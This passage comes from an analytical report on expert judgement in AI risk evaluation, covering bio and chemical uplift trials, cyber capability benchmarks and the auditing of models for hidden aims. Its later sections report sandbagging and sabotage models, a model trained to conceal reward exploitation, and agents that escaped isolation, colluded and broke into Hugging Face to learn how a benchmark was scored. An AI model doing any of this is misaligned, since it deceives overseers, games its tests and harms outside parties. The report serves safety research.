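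| Biological mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% | No |
| Radiological weapon delivered | 23% | 25% | 7% | Yes |
| Radiological mass casualties | 21% | 21% | 2% | Yes |
| Nuclear material delivered | 8% | 14% | 17% | No |

The radiological plans met both thresholds partly because those thresholds were low. A 23% estimate for delivery would have fallen below the chemical and biological thresholds. Operational experts gave biological and radiological plans the same 25% chance of delivery.

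The two panels disagreed most about biological mass casualties, where the operational experts' estimate was 7.5 times the other panel's. At least one panel must therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.7 or more. The operational experts may have assumed that the science would work. If each panel knows about obstacles that the other overlooks, taking the lower estimate is reasonable, but even that may be too high, because an attacker has to overcome both kinds of obstacle.

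Averaging each panel's ratings doesn't solve this. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of expert estimates of accident risk, Rae and Alexander (2017) explain that averaging helps when some experts guess too high and others too low. If a whole panel errs in the same direction, its average is no better than a typical member's estimate.

The chemical estimates also look odd because technical experts gave an 11% chance of delivering a weapon and the same chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every weapon delivered would cause them. In the historical data, about 5% of the chemical attacks that went ahead caused mass casualties (11 of 214). The comparison isn't entirely fair, since many past attackers weren't trying to harm a hundred people, while the study's participants were told to plan for that. Still, a nearly twentyfold difference suggests that the graders didn't have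 the historical record in mind.

### How well experts estimate rare hazards

Comparing a grader's 21% with a historical 2% makes sense only if the grader's probabilities are roughly right, and research on rare hazards gives little reason to expect that they are. In 2001 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts' and laypeople's judgements of risk and, as Wright and colleagues report, found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

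The belief that experts judge risk better came largely from one of the nine studies, published in 1985 by Paul Slovic and others. Fifteen experts rated the risk of 30 hazards, including smoking, surgery and nuclear power. Their ratings correlated 0.92 with annual deaths from each hazard, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three groups of laypeople. But participants were asked to rate "risk", and laypeople may have considered whether people choose a hazard or can control it, as well as how many it kills. The experts also included a geographer and a lawyer, who had no special knowledge of most of the hazards. Most of the other studies showed only that experts and the public gave different answers, not whose were more accurate.

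A 2002 study gave experts a better chance by asking life insurance underwriters and students how often various hazards kill people. Both groups ranked the hazards roughly correctly but overestimated how often they kill. The underwriters were no more accurate than the students when estimating deaths directly. They were more accurate when judging how many times more deaths one hazard caused than another, although both groups understated the differences.

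Rae and Alexander point out that even this test favoured the underwriters, who regularly see mortality data at work. They write that when the answer isn't known in advance, experts lose their small advantage in accuracy but remain confident, giving narrower ranges than laypeople.

Grading attack plans is harder to learn than underwriting. Operational experts may have investigated real plots, but they learn mostly about the ones that came to the authorities' attention. Technical experts have had no feedback on plans like these. A single outcome also can't show whether a probability estimate was right. In a 2005 survey by the office of US Senator Richard Lugar, cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Neither an attack nor five years without one would have shown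 that this estimate was wrong.

Such judgements still feed into broader estimates of risk. One threshold behind the same report's estimate for lone attackers is that a panel of experts judges AI-assisted plans "satisfactory". If the panel is too generous or too strict, the error carries over into any decision about whether a model has reached the dangerous level.

### Ranking plans and finding fatal errors

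An uplift study doesn't need accurate probabilities if it only compares groups. If graders rate every plan as five times as likely to succeed as it really is, both groups' scores are inflated, but the better group still comes out ahead. The underwriters' results are encouraging because the underwriters ranked the hazards fairly well, but they understated the differences between hazards. Graders who did the same could make a large uplift look small, and it might then fall short of the 10-point increase Amazon requires.

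Graders might also rank plans by how well they are written. A model can easily make a plan longer and more fluent without making it more likely to work. Amazon told graders not to penalise a brief note if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied more detail. This reduces the advantage of good writing, but it also requires experts to guess what a beginner knows, which they tend to overestimate.

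Experts can more credibly claim to spot a fatal mistake in a plan than to predict that the plan will work. A grader needs to be right about only one essential step to reject a plan, but about every essential step to endorse it. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where it concerns "well understood local causal mechanisms". Whether a particular reaction will produce a particular substance is a question of this kind, but the chance that a stranger will complete an attack also depends on persistence, luck and whether the police intervene.

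Colleagues can also check a specific objection more easily than an overall score. But Amazon told technical experts that nobody needed to know which steps were wrong or why, and asked them only to reflect the mistakes in their scores. This saved time and may have kept dangerous corrections out of the records, but a colleague who sees a 4 for accuracy can't tell whether the grader found a real error or misunderstood the plan.

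A fatal error in a written plan may not stop a real attacker, who could spend months testing and correcting the plan. Amazon's participants had six hours, or ten if they returned for the second day. If graders find a fatal error in every plan, we learn that these people couldn't produce a sound plan in that time, but not whether they would have failed with more.

### Anthropic's graded trials

Anthropic has run a trial in which graders look for specific errors. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders mark it out of 96 and check 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. They can compare the protocol with the known procedure, which gives them a firmer basis for their marks than Amazon's graders had.

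People using Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, made an average of 6.6 of these critical mistakes, compared with 5.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.5 and 8.4 for those using Opus 4. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to finish, the Opus 4.6 group had three, and the Opus 4 group had two. Groups with more time made fewer mistakes, so these averages are weak evidence of which model helped most.

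The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview in April is fairer, because that group also had three days. Anthropic reports that the group's 12 members averaged 4.3 critical mistakes and that the model working alone averaged 4.0. This suggests that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at the task and that the biologists using it added little. The best protocol written by a person with the model still had two critical mistakes.

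Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical mistakes notable. But the average can be misleading, because an attacker needs a protocol with no critical mistakes. If mistakes at the 18 points were independent, fewer than 1 person in 100 would get everything right at an average of 4.3, compared with about 15 in 100 at an average of 1.8. Real mistakes cluster in the weaker protocols, so both shares would probably be higher. A fairly small fall in the average could still mean a large rise in the number of people with a sound protocol, so Anthropic would do better to set its threshold on that number.

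Other trials rely on graders' overall verdicts. In April, ten biologists each had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if outside graders had found it credible, substantially improved by the model, and clearly different from the results with earlier models. The graders found no such plan. In June, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. Every plan had critical gaps. A similar chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who didn't, so one unusually good or bad plan in the smaller group could have changed the result.

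Red-teamers came to a more worrying conclusion in June, rating the scenarios they had developed with Mythos 5 as largely feasible. They had more relevant expertise than the trial teams, so their scenarios may really have been better. In September, Anthropic had its own science fellows try a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1. The fellows' plans were rated only marginally feasible, while the expert red-teamers' plans were again rated largely feasible.

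But the red-teamers in June were also grading their own work. One expert who tested Mythos Preview warned that the model may seem most helpful in the fields users know least, because they can't recognise its mistakes there. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by mixing the red-teamers' scenarios with the trial teams' and having outside graders score them all without knowing who wrote which.

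The outside graders may also be too strict. A diligent expert can probably find a gap in almost any plan written in 16 hours, so these graders might reject even a sound one. Evaluators could test this by giving them write-ups of harmless procedures that laboratories have already completed, some accurate and some with an essential step changed. If the graders also found critical gaps in the accurate write-ups, their rejection of every attack plan would be much less reassuring.

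## Where does security expertise count in judging cyber capability?

Security specialists can copy a target onto their own machine, run the attack, and often see within minutes whether it worked, which graders of biological attack plans can't do. But running the attack answers only one of the questions that matter when a company decides whether to release a model. Evaluators also have to judge how hard a task would be for a person, whether a test resembles the networks that attackers face, and how much harm the model would cause. Specialists get prompt feedback on whether a flaw is real, some feedback on difficulty and realism, and very little on harm.

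### Does the flaw exist, and can an attacker use it?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a weakness in software, while developing an exploit means working out how to use that weakness, for example to crash the program or take control of it. A working exploit also proves that the weakness is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, produced relatively few false alarms.

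People who know a piece of software well can usually settle whether a particular report of a flaw in it is right. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, found that Mythos Preview had reported one real but minor flaw and four that weren't real. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools had. This is good evidence about curl, which several AI scanners had already searched, but weak evidence about software that nobody had searched as carefully. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the same model to be as good as elite security researchers, and both verdicts could be right.

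*Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how specialists at the security firm VulnCheck check exploits by running them on targets they have built themselves. By mid-August 2026, they had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups that year, and fake AI-written exploits had become common for high-profile flaws. But the team's most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit code, which a careful programmer could have noticed too.

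Test runs are better at showing that an attack works than at showing that no attack could. ExploitGym tests whether a model can use each of 898 real vulnerabilities to run code of its choice, and estimates that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of them. Epoch AI used 65%, so a model that succeeded on half of the 898 would be counted as exploiting about 77% of the exploitable ones. The estimate is an expert judgement, and no number of failed attempts can fully confirm it. It mattered little in this case, because Epoch AI's results barely changed with any figure from 50% upwards.

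### How hard is the task for a person?

Evaluators often describe what a model can do by how long the same work would take a person. The best-known measure of this kind, METR's time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Lyptus Research has applied the idea to cybersecurity.

Errors in the human times carry over directly into the horizon. If every task takes people twice as long as the evaluators think, the true horizon is twice the published one, but the growth rate is unaffected. If only the times for the longest tasks are wrong, the growth rate will be wrong too. Those tasks are the most expensive to time, so evaluators have the most reason to rely on specialists' estimates for them.

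Even measured task times depend on who did the work. METR found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's own maintainers to resolve issues in its code. A specialist estimating how long a task takes therefore needs to know whether the person doing it has seen the system before.

Measured human solving times predict which cyber tasks models can solve. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the solver has to find a piece of hidden text, often by breaking into a system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the tasks that took the fastest team under 21 minutes, 50% of those that took 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of those that took longer.

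A difficulty ranking that agreed closely with expert judgement was a poor guide to which tasks an AI agent solved. BountyBench consists of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and it has no reliable data on how long the tasks take people. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had a language model rank 47 of the tasks by difficulty and asked a specialist to rank some of them as a check. They report that expert rankings correlated highly with the model's. But the best AI agent they knew of solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The average of those ranks is about 23, close to the 24 expected from choosing tasks at random.

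Five tasks are too few to show that the ranking was useless, and tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for a model. Still, the specialist's agreement with the ranking did not mean that either could predict which tasks an agent would solve.

Specialists can also say when a measured time is misleading. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier SaferAI pilot in which cybersecurity experts looked at five Cybench tasks. The fastest team took 42 minutes to solve the second task and 123 to solve the third. But one expert thought the third was more tedious and required less creativity, so a model that could solve it would be less useful to an attacker than one that could solve the second.

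The experts had already seen the times, so their comments can't show how well they would have estimated them. Evaluators could test this with little effort by asking specialists to estimate the times without seeing them, then comparing the estimates with how long people actually took.

### Is the test realistic?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in a sequence of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these tests. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one range in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

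A security specialist would want to know whether anyone was defending the network. Nobody was, according to AISI's paper on the ranges, as quoted in dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No team responded to alerts, models weren't penalized for triggering them, and the security software wasn't set to block attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

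An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would get past a security team should ask penetration testers. Companies pay these testers to break into their networks, and the testers soon learn whether they succeeded and often whether anyone noticed. Defenders learn less from experience because they may never hear about the intrusions they miss.

Penetration testing could also directly check how well a cyber range represents a real network. A company could run the same model against the range and, under supervision, against its own network, and compare how far it got in each. If the model regularly finished the range but set off an alarm on the real network within an hour, the range would be a poor guide to attacks on defended companies.

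Specialists also know about obstacles that technical tests leave out. In SaferAI's later study, they discussed whether better models would bring more people into ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Some said the hardest barrier is getting into an established group, which criminals usually have to do, and that one group, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code, though victims might not take threats from an unknown name seriously. A generalist looking only at benchmark scores would probably have missed these points.

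Knowing what a test leaves out doesn't tell specialists how much the omission matters. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues asked how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully with a model's help, given the hardest Cybench task the model could solve. They told the experts that the probability without a model was 25%. The experts worked in two groups and gave final estimates after discussing each task. Their estimates for the first four tasks were:

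| Fastest team's time on the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 123 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |

For the 244-minute task, Group A expected the model to add about 33 percentage points on average, and Group B expected 8. Group A argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

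Only three people in Group A and two in Group B gave estimates for that task. Agreement within a group is also weak evidence, because its members had heard the same arguments. One member of Group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tests won't resolve the disagreement, and they recommend uplift studies. Cybench is no longer much help because Mythos Preview solves nearly all of it.

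### From a benchmark score to dollars of damage

Later in 2025, SaferAI tried to estimate the harm itself. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing weapons designs. For each one they calculated

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

and asked how a model would change each term. They divided the probability of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network, gaining greater privileges and moving to other machines.

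Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, in which groups of about ten criminals use ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. SaferAI assumed that without AI, 10 such groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million of damage a year.

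SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated ten quantities, such as the number of attackers or the chance of completing a step, for each of five hypothetical models of increasing ability. Each model could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. The experts gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

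The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, though Murray and colleagues note that a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart two answers can be. Disagreement about these quantities also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. In some cases, the experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were more than ten times as large as those from the language models SaferAI tried as stand-ins for them.

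Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. Some experts therefore seemed much more aware than others that they might be wrong, although the whole group could still have been far from the truth.

Small disagreements about individual steps of an attack can compound into a large disagreement about damage. Suppose one expert puts the probability of success 10% higher than another at each of five steps. The first expert's estimate of annual damage will then be 61% higher (1.1⁵ = 1.61). If that expert also expects twice as many attackers, the estimate will be 3.2 times as high.

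Part of the difficulty was that the benchmark tasks had little to do with some of the steps. SaferAI used Cybench to predict how AI would affect ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography tasks might show how well criminals could lock a victim's files. Many experts found it hard to draw conclusions about negotiation from these tasks. They pointed out that payment often depends on company policy and that professional negotiators may be involved. Extortion was among the steps where their probability estimates differed most. Estimates also varied widely for moving between machines, and SaferAI acknowledged that neither benchmark was a good fit for that step.

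One expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one of the quantities. Murray and colleagues note that this breaks the pattern of harder tasks leading to more uplift. The expert may have been careless, but someone who thinks the benchmark is irrelevant to that quantity would be right to give the same estimate each time. Another expert's estimate was only a third of the no-AI figure SaferAI had supplied, and this looks more like a mistake.

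Specialists seem more reliable when they can compare an estimate with past attacks. Murray and colleagues report giving a reviewer 12 probabilities for attacks without AI. They had deliberately falsified three of these, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This was only one person, and spotting a wrong number is easier than supplying the right one. But the result suggests that the reviewer knew roughly how often such attacks succeed, which nobody could have known for attacks using a model that didn't yet exist.

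Even without AI, past attacks give experts only rough feedback on their predictions. Murray and colleagues found recent estimates of the average ransom payment ranging from about $550,000 to $2.73 million, depending on which firm was counting and which victims it included. In one survey firm's figures, the average rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. If AI raised payments by half, an expert who had predicted that increase might not be able to confirm it from such data. Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions.

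### Comparing reactions to Mythos with events in 2026

People reacted strongly to the release of Mythos Preview before most of them could test it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called for urgent government action. A sceptic quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, said the announcement "smells overhyped to me" and cited a gut feeling. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, found opinions ranging from the view that damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars to the view that small open models could do similar things.

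By June there was enough evidence to check some of this. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who saw little difference between the two models had been looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview. Scored tests, rather than intuition, showed that the sceptics were wrong about exploit development.

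They had a stronger case about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The sceptic whom Marcus quoted had asked under what conditions the model found the flaws and how much people had helped, which was more useful than the gut feeling.

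Nobody can settle the disagreement about harm in the same way. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix flaws first, which may have prevented the damage the most worried people expected. A forecast that a model "could" cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage also can't be scored without a probability and a date.

In the available counts, known flaws have risen much more than flaws that attackers use, and the smaller rise is uncertain. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. Microsoft announced 1,415 vulnerabilities in October, and attackers had exploited one of them.

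Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a 67% rise in the monthly rate. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's figure for the growth as almost 100%, perhaps because it compares different periods.

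The share of known flaws that attackers exploit is the figure most likely to mislead. If the number of known flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, even though a low and steady share would sound reassuring.

The share is also a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. A list of flaws credited to AI will consist mostly of defenders' discoveries, because defenders usually report the flaws they find with AI, while attackers don't announce how they found theirs. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published fixes and attack systems that haven't installed them. The flaws they exploit this way may originally have been found without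 AI.

None of these figures measures damage, and some damage may come from events the experts weren't asked about. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios involve human attackers using AI, so they don't cover cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

A controlled uplift study could test part of what the specialists disagree about. Researchers could ask people with basic security training to attack a simulated company network, give half of them a model, and have a security team defend the network. Beforehand, specialists would predict how far participants with and without the model would get and how often the defenders would catch them. Researchers could get most of the results from the network's logs the same day, so they could repeat the study with each new model and tell the specialists how accurate their predictions were. If people with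 the model did only slightly better, Group B's view of how much models help criminals would look stronger.

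## Can experts tell when a model is deceiving them?

A network's logs show how far an attacker got but not the attacker's motive, and for some risks the motive matters most. A model that behaves well only because it has identified the situation as a test may behave badly later, so developers want to know what goals it is pursuing and whether it is hiding anything. Specialists often look for the answers in the model's writing and records of its actions. Police officers and judges make similar assessments of suspects and witnesses, and psychologists have measured how accurately people do this, using statements that the researchers know to be true or false.

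### How well people catch human liars

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to decide on the spot whether someone was lying, without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

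This is better than chance, but it helps little when liars are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 travellers are lying about their luggage. A customs officer who judged as well as the average participant would suspect about 5 of the liars and 35 of the honest travellers. About 12% of the suspects would be lying, compared with 10% of all travellers.

Professionals are no better than other people at detecting lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists averaged 55.5% accuracy and other people 54.2%, which is not a significant difference. Accuracy was also unrelated to experience, education or confidence. Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for experts either.

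Despite these averages, a few people could be very good at catching lies. Bond and DePaulo looked for them in a second analysis, published in 2008, and found that judges hardly differed in ability, while speakers differed much more. Judgements "depend more on the liar than the judge", as Bond puts it in Science News' *Lie defectives*, because some people seem honest or dishonest whatever they say.

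One reason for the poor results is low cue validity, meaning that the signs of lying are weak. *Why do lie-catchers fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) used the lens model to test whether people fail because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. People strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), but the weakness of the signs limited their accuracy more than their choice of signs did.

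Poor feedback is probably another reason experience doesn't help detectives spot lies. A detective who wrongly believes or disbelieves a suspect may never find out. This explanation is based on how the job works, not on a count of how often detectives learn the truth. Because the signs of lying are so weak, detectives would learn little even from perfect feedback.

Gordon Wright and colleagues accept these findings but point out that they hold only for the kinds of experiment researchers have used so far. An investigator with a few days can check a suspect's story against phone records or a witness's account, so someone who is poor at judging on the spot whether a person is lying may still be a good investigator.

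### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives experts something to examine in place of a face or voice, but this text may not be an accurate record of what led to the answer.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can follow a model's written reasoning. They had two models reason through simple maths problems, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and ran the model again to see whether a particular later sentence changed. For each of 50 questions, 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree looked at four earlier sentences and chose the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People with experience of AI did no better. Even when at least half the participants chose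 the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

In one example, the later sentence gave the length of a sprint, and the earlier sentence that influenced it was filler saying that the model would go step by step. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that contained the same figure, but deleting that one changed nothing, presumably because the figure was also in the original question.

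This was a narrow test. The participants did not read transcripts for a living, and they had to trace how one sentence affects another, which is harder than noticing a stated plan to cheat.

Written reasoning can also leave out what drove the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but they mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20% to 30% of cases. A reader can therefore learn something when a model states an intention and then acts on it, but very little when it states none.

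Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute compare research on scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers don't share) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. The people with the most experience of the apes had no control conditions with which they could have found their mistakes.

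Some AI experiments have a similar weakness. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and it sometimes acted unethically to do so. A reader who sees only the transcript can't tell how much of that behaviour came from the instruction. Running the same scenario without the instruction would help show this.

Nobody has yet spent a career judging models' motives and learning whether those judgements were right. Some researchers have read thousands of transcripts, but rarely from a model whose aims were already known. Unlike an interrogator with a suspect, however, researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point with one condition changed, as many times as they like. They can also train a model to have a particular aim, so that they know the right answer before anyone looks for it.

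### Planting an aim and asking people to find it

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden aim or habit, and another group tries to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, with a model it had trained to exploit the way its answers were rewarded and to keep this secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

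Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human auditors vary in skill, that they can't replay a game without already knowing the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. Anthropic therefore gave the 2025 game to an AI agent, which can start each attempt afresh.

Other researchers have varied the models as well as the auditors. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked evaluators which of five models were hiding some of their ability. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two harmless models with three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and had an AI agent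 investigate them.

| Exercise | Who investigated | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the 2025 game | AI agent | Chat, a search of the training data, tools that read the model's internal activity | Found the aim in 13% of attempts |
| Same | Many AI agents, findings pooled | Same | 42% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 3 or 4 evaluators, 160 hours of work | Transcripts, prompts, tools that read internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
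| Same, second phase | Same team, 80 more hours | Also allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | About 2,100 test conversations | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Same | One experienced auditor, up to 2 hours | The agent's conversations, scores and summaries | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat only | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
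| Same | AI agent | Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% |

### Did experience or tools make the difference?

The human auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' exercise was Sam Bowman, who does similar work on Anthropic's real models before release. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company, and each harmless model a less than 50% chance. The AI agent had already flagged the sabotage in almost all of its summaries of the relevant conversations, but in its overall report the sabotage was lost among thousands of other conversations, many of which showed milder faults. Bowman read the conversations with the most worrying scores, and some of them contained explicit statements that the model meant to sabotage Anthropic.

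Experience may have helped the auditor choose what to read and how seriously to take it. But a newcomer could also go through the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues could easily test whether experience mattered by giving the same conversations to a dozen people who have never audited a model.

Taylor and colleagues' evaluators did much worse, though they had far more time. In the first phase they missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. Calling every model honest would have got three right instead of one. However, their opponents had built the models to fool them, and had given the harmless ones odd behaviors that looked suspicious. Bowman's saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the models than with the auditors' skill.

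The evidence about tools is better, because Sheshadri and colleagues changed only the tools and kept the same investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The most helpful tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. It raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the agent's most useful tools were training-data search and the tools that read the model's internal activity.

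Tools can also be misleading. One tool adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but it cut the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The adjusted models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time on them. With the hardest group of models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with chat alone.

The agent sometimes reached the wrong conclusion even with good evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery even though the summaries described it directly. An experienced auditor might have avoided that mistake, and might also have known when to distrust a confession. Neither possibility has been tested, because none of these exercises compared experienced and inexperienced people on the same models.

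A tool can look better than it is if its users already know where to search. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a method that ranks patterns in a model's internal activity. In all six runs, the method ranked the pattern for the planted aim (in one case, promoting a fictional dessert brand) first. But it did so by comparing conversations that brought out the aim with others that didn't. The researchers already had these conversations, whereas a real auditor would have to find them first.

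Planted aims may also be easier to find than aims that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training like theirs changes a small and recognisable part of a model. A good record in auditing games shows that someone can find planted aims, but it is only partial evidence that they can find accidental ones.

### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to infer a motive that nobody had knowingly planted in the models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators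 had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

The agents had been working on ExploitGym, where a large share of the tasks are impossible. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored rather than to steal the answers. The agents often wrote about this aim, and it is plausible because many were already confident that their own task was impossible. A stolen solution would not have helped them, but knowing how to trick the scoring could have.

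METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. These explanations rely more heavily on the agents' own accounts. One OpenAI researcher suggested another possible cause, that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but investigating this wasn't part of METR's agreed task.

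Three people couldn't read everything in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). METR used about $400,000 of computing to have AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

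METR's staff caught that error and believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the others. This favours human judgement, although it concerns whether an action was deceptive, which is easier to establish than why an agent took it. METR says it can't rule out that the analysis agents deliberately misled it, but it found no specific case of lying.

### Changing what a model believes

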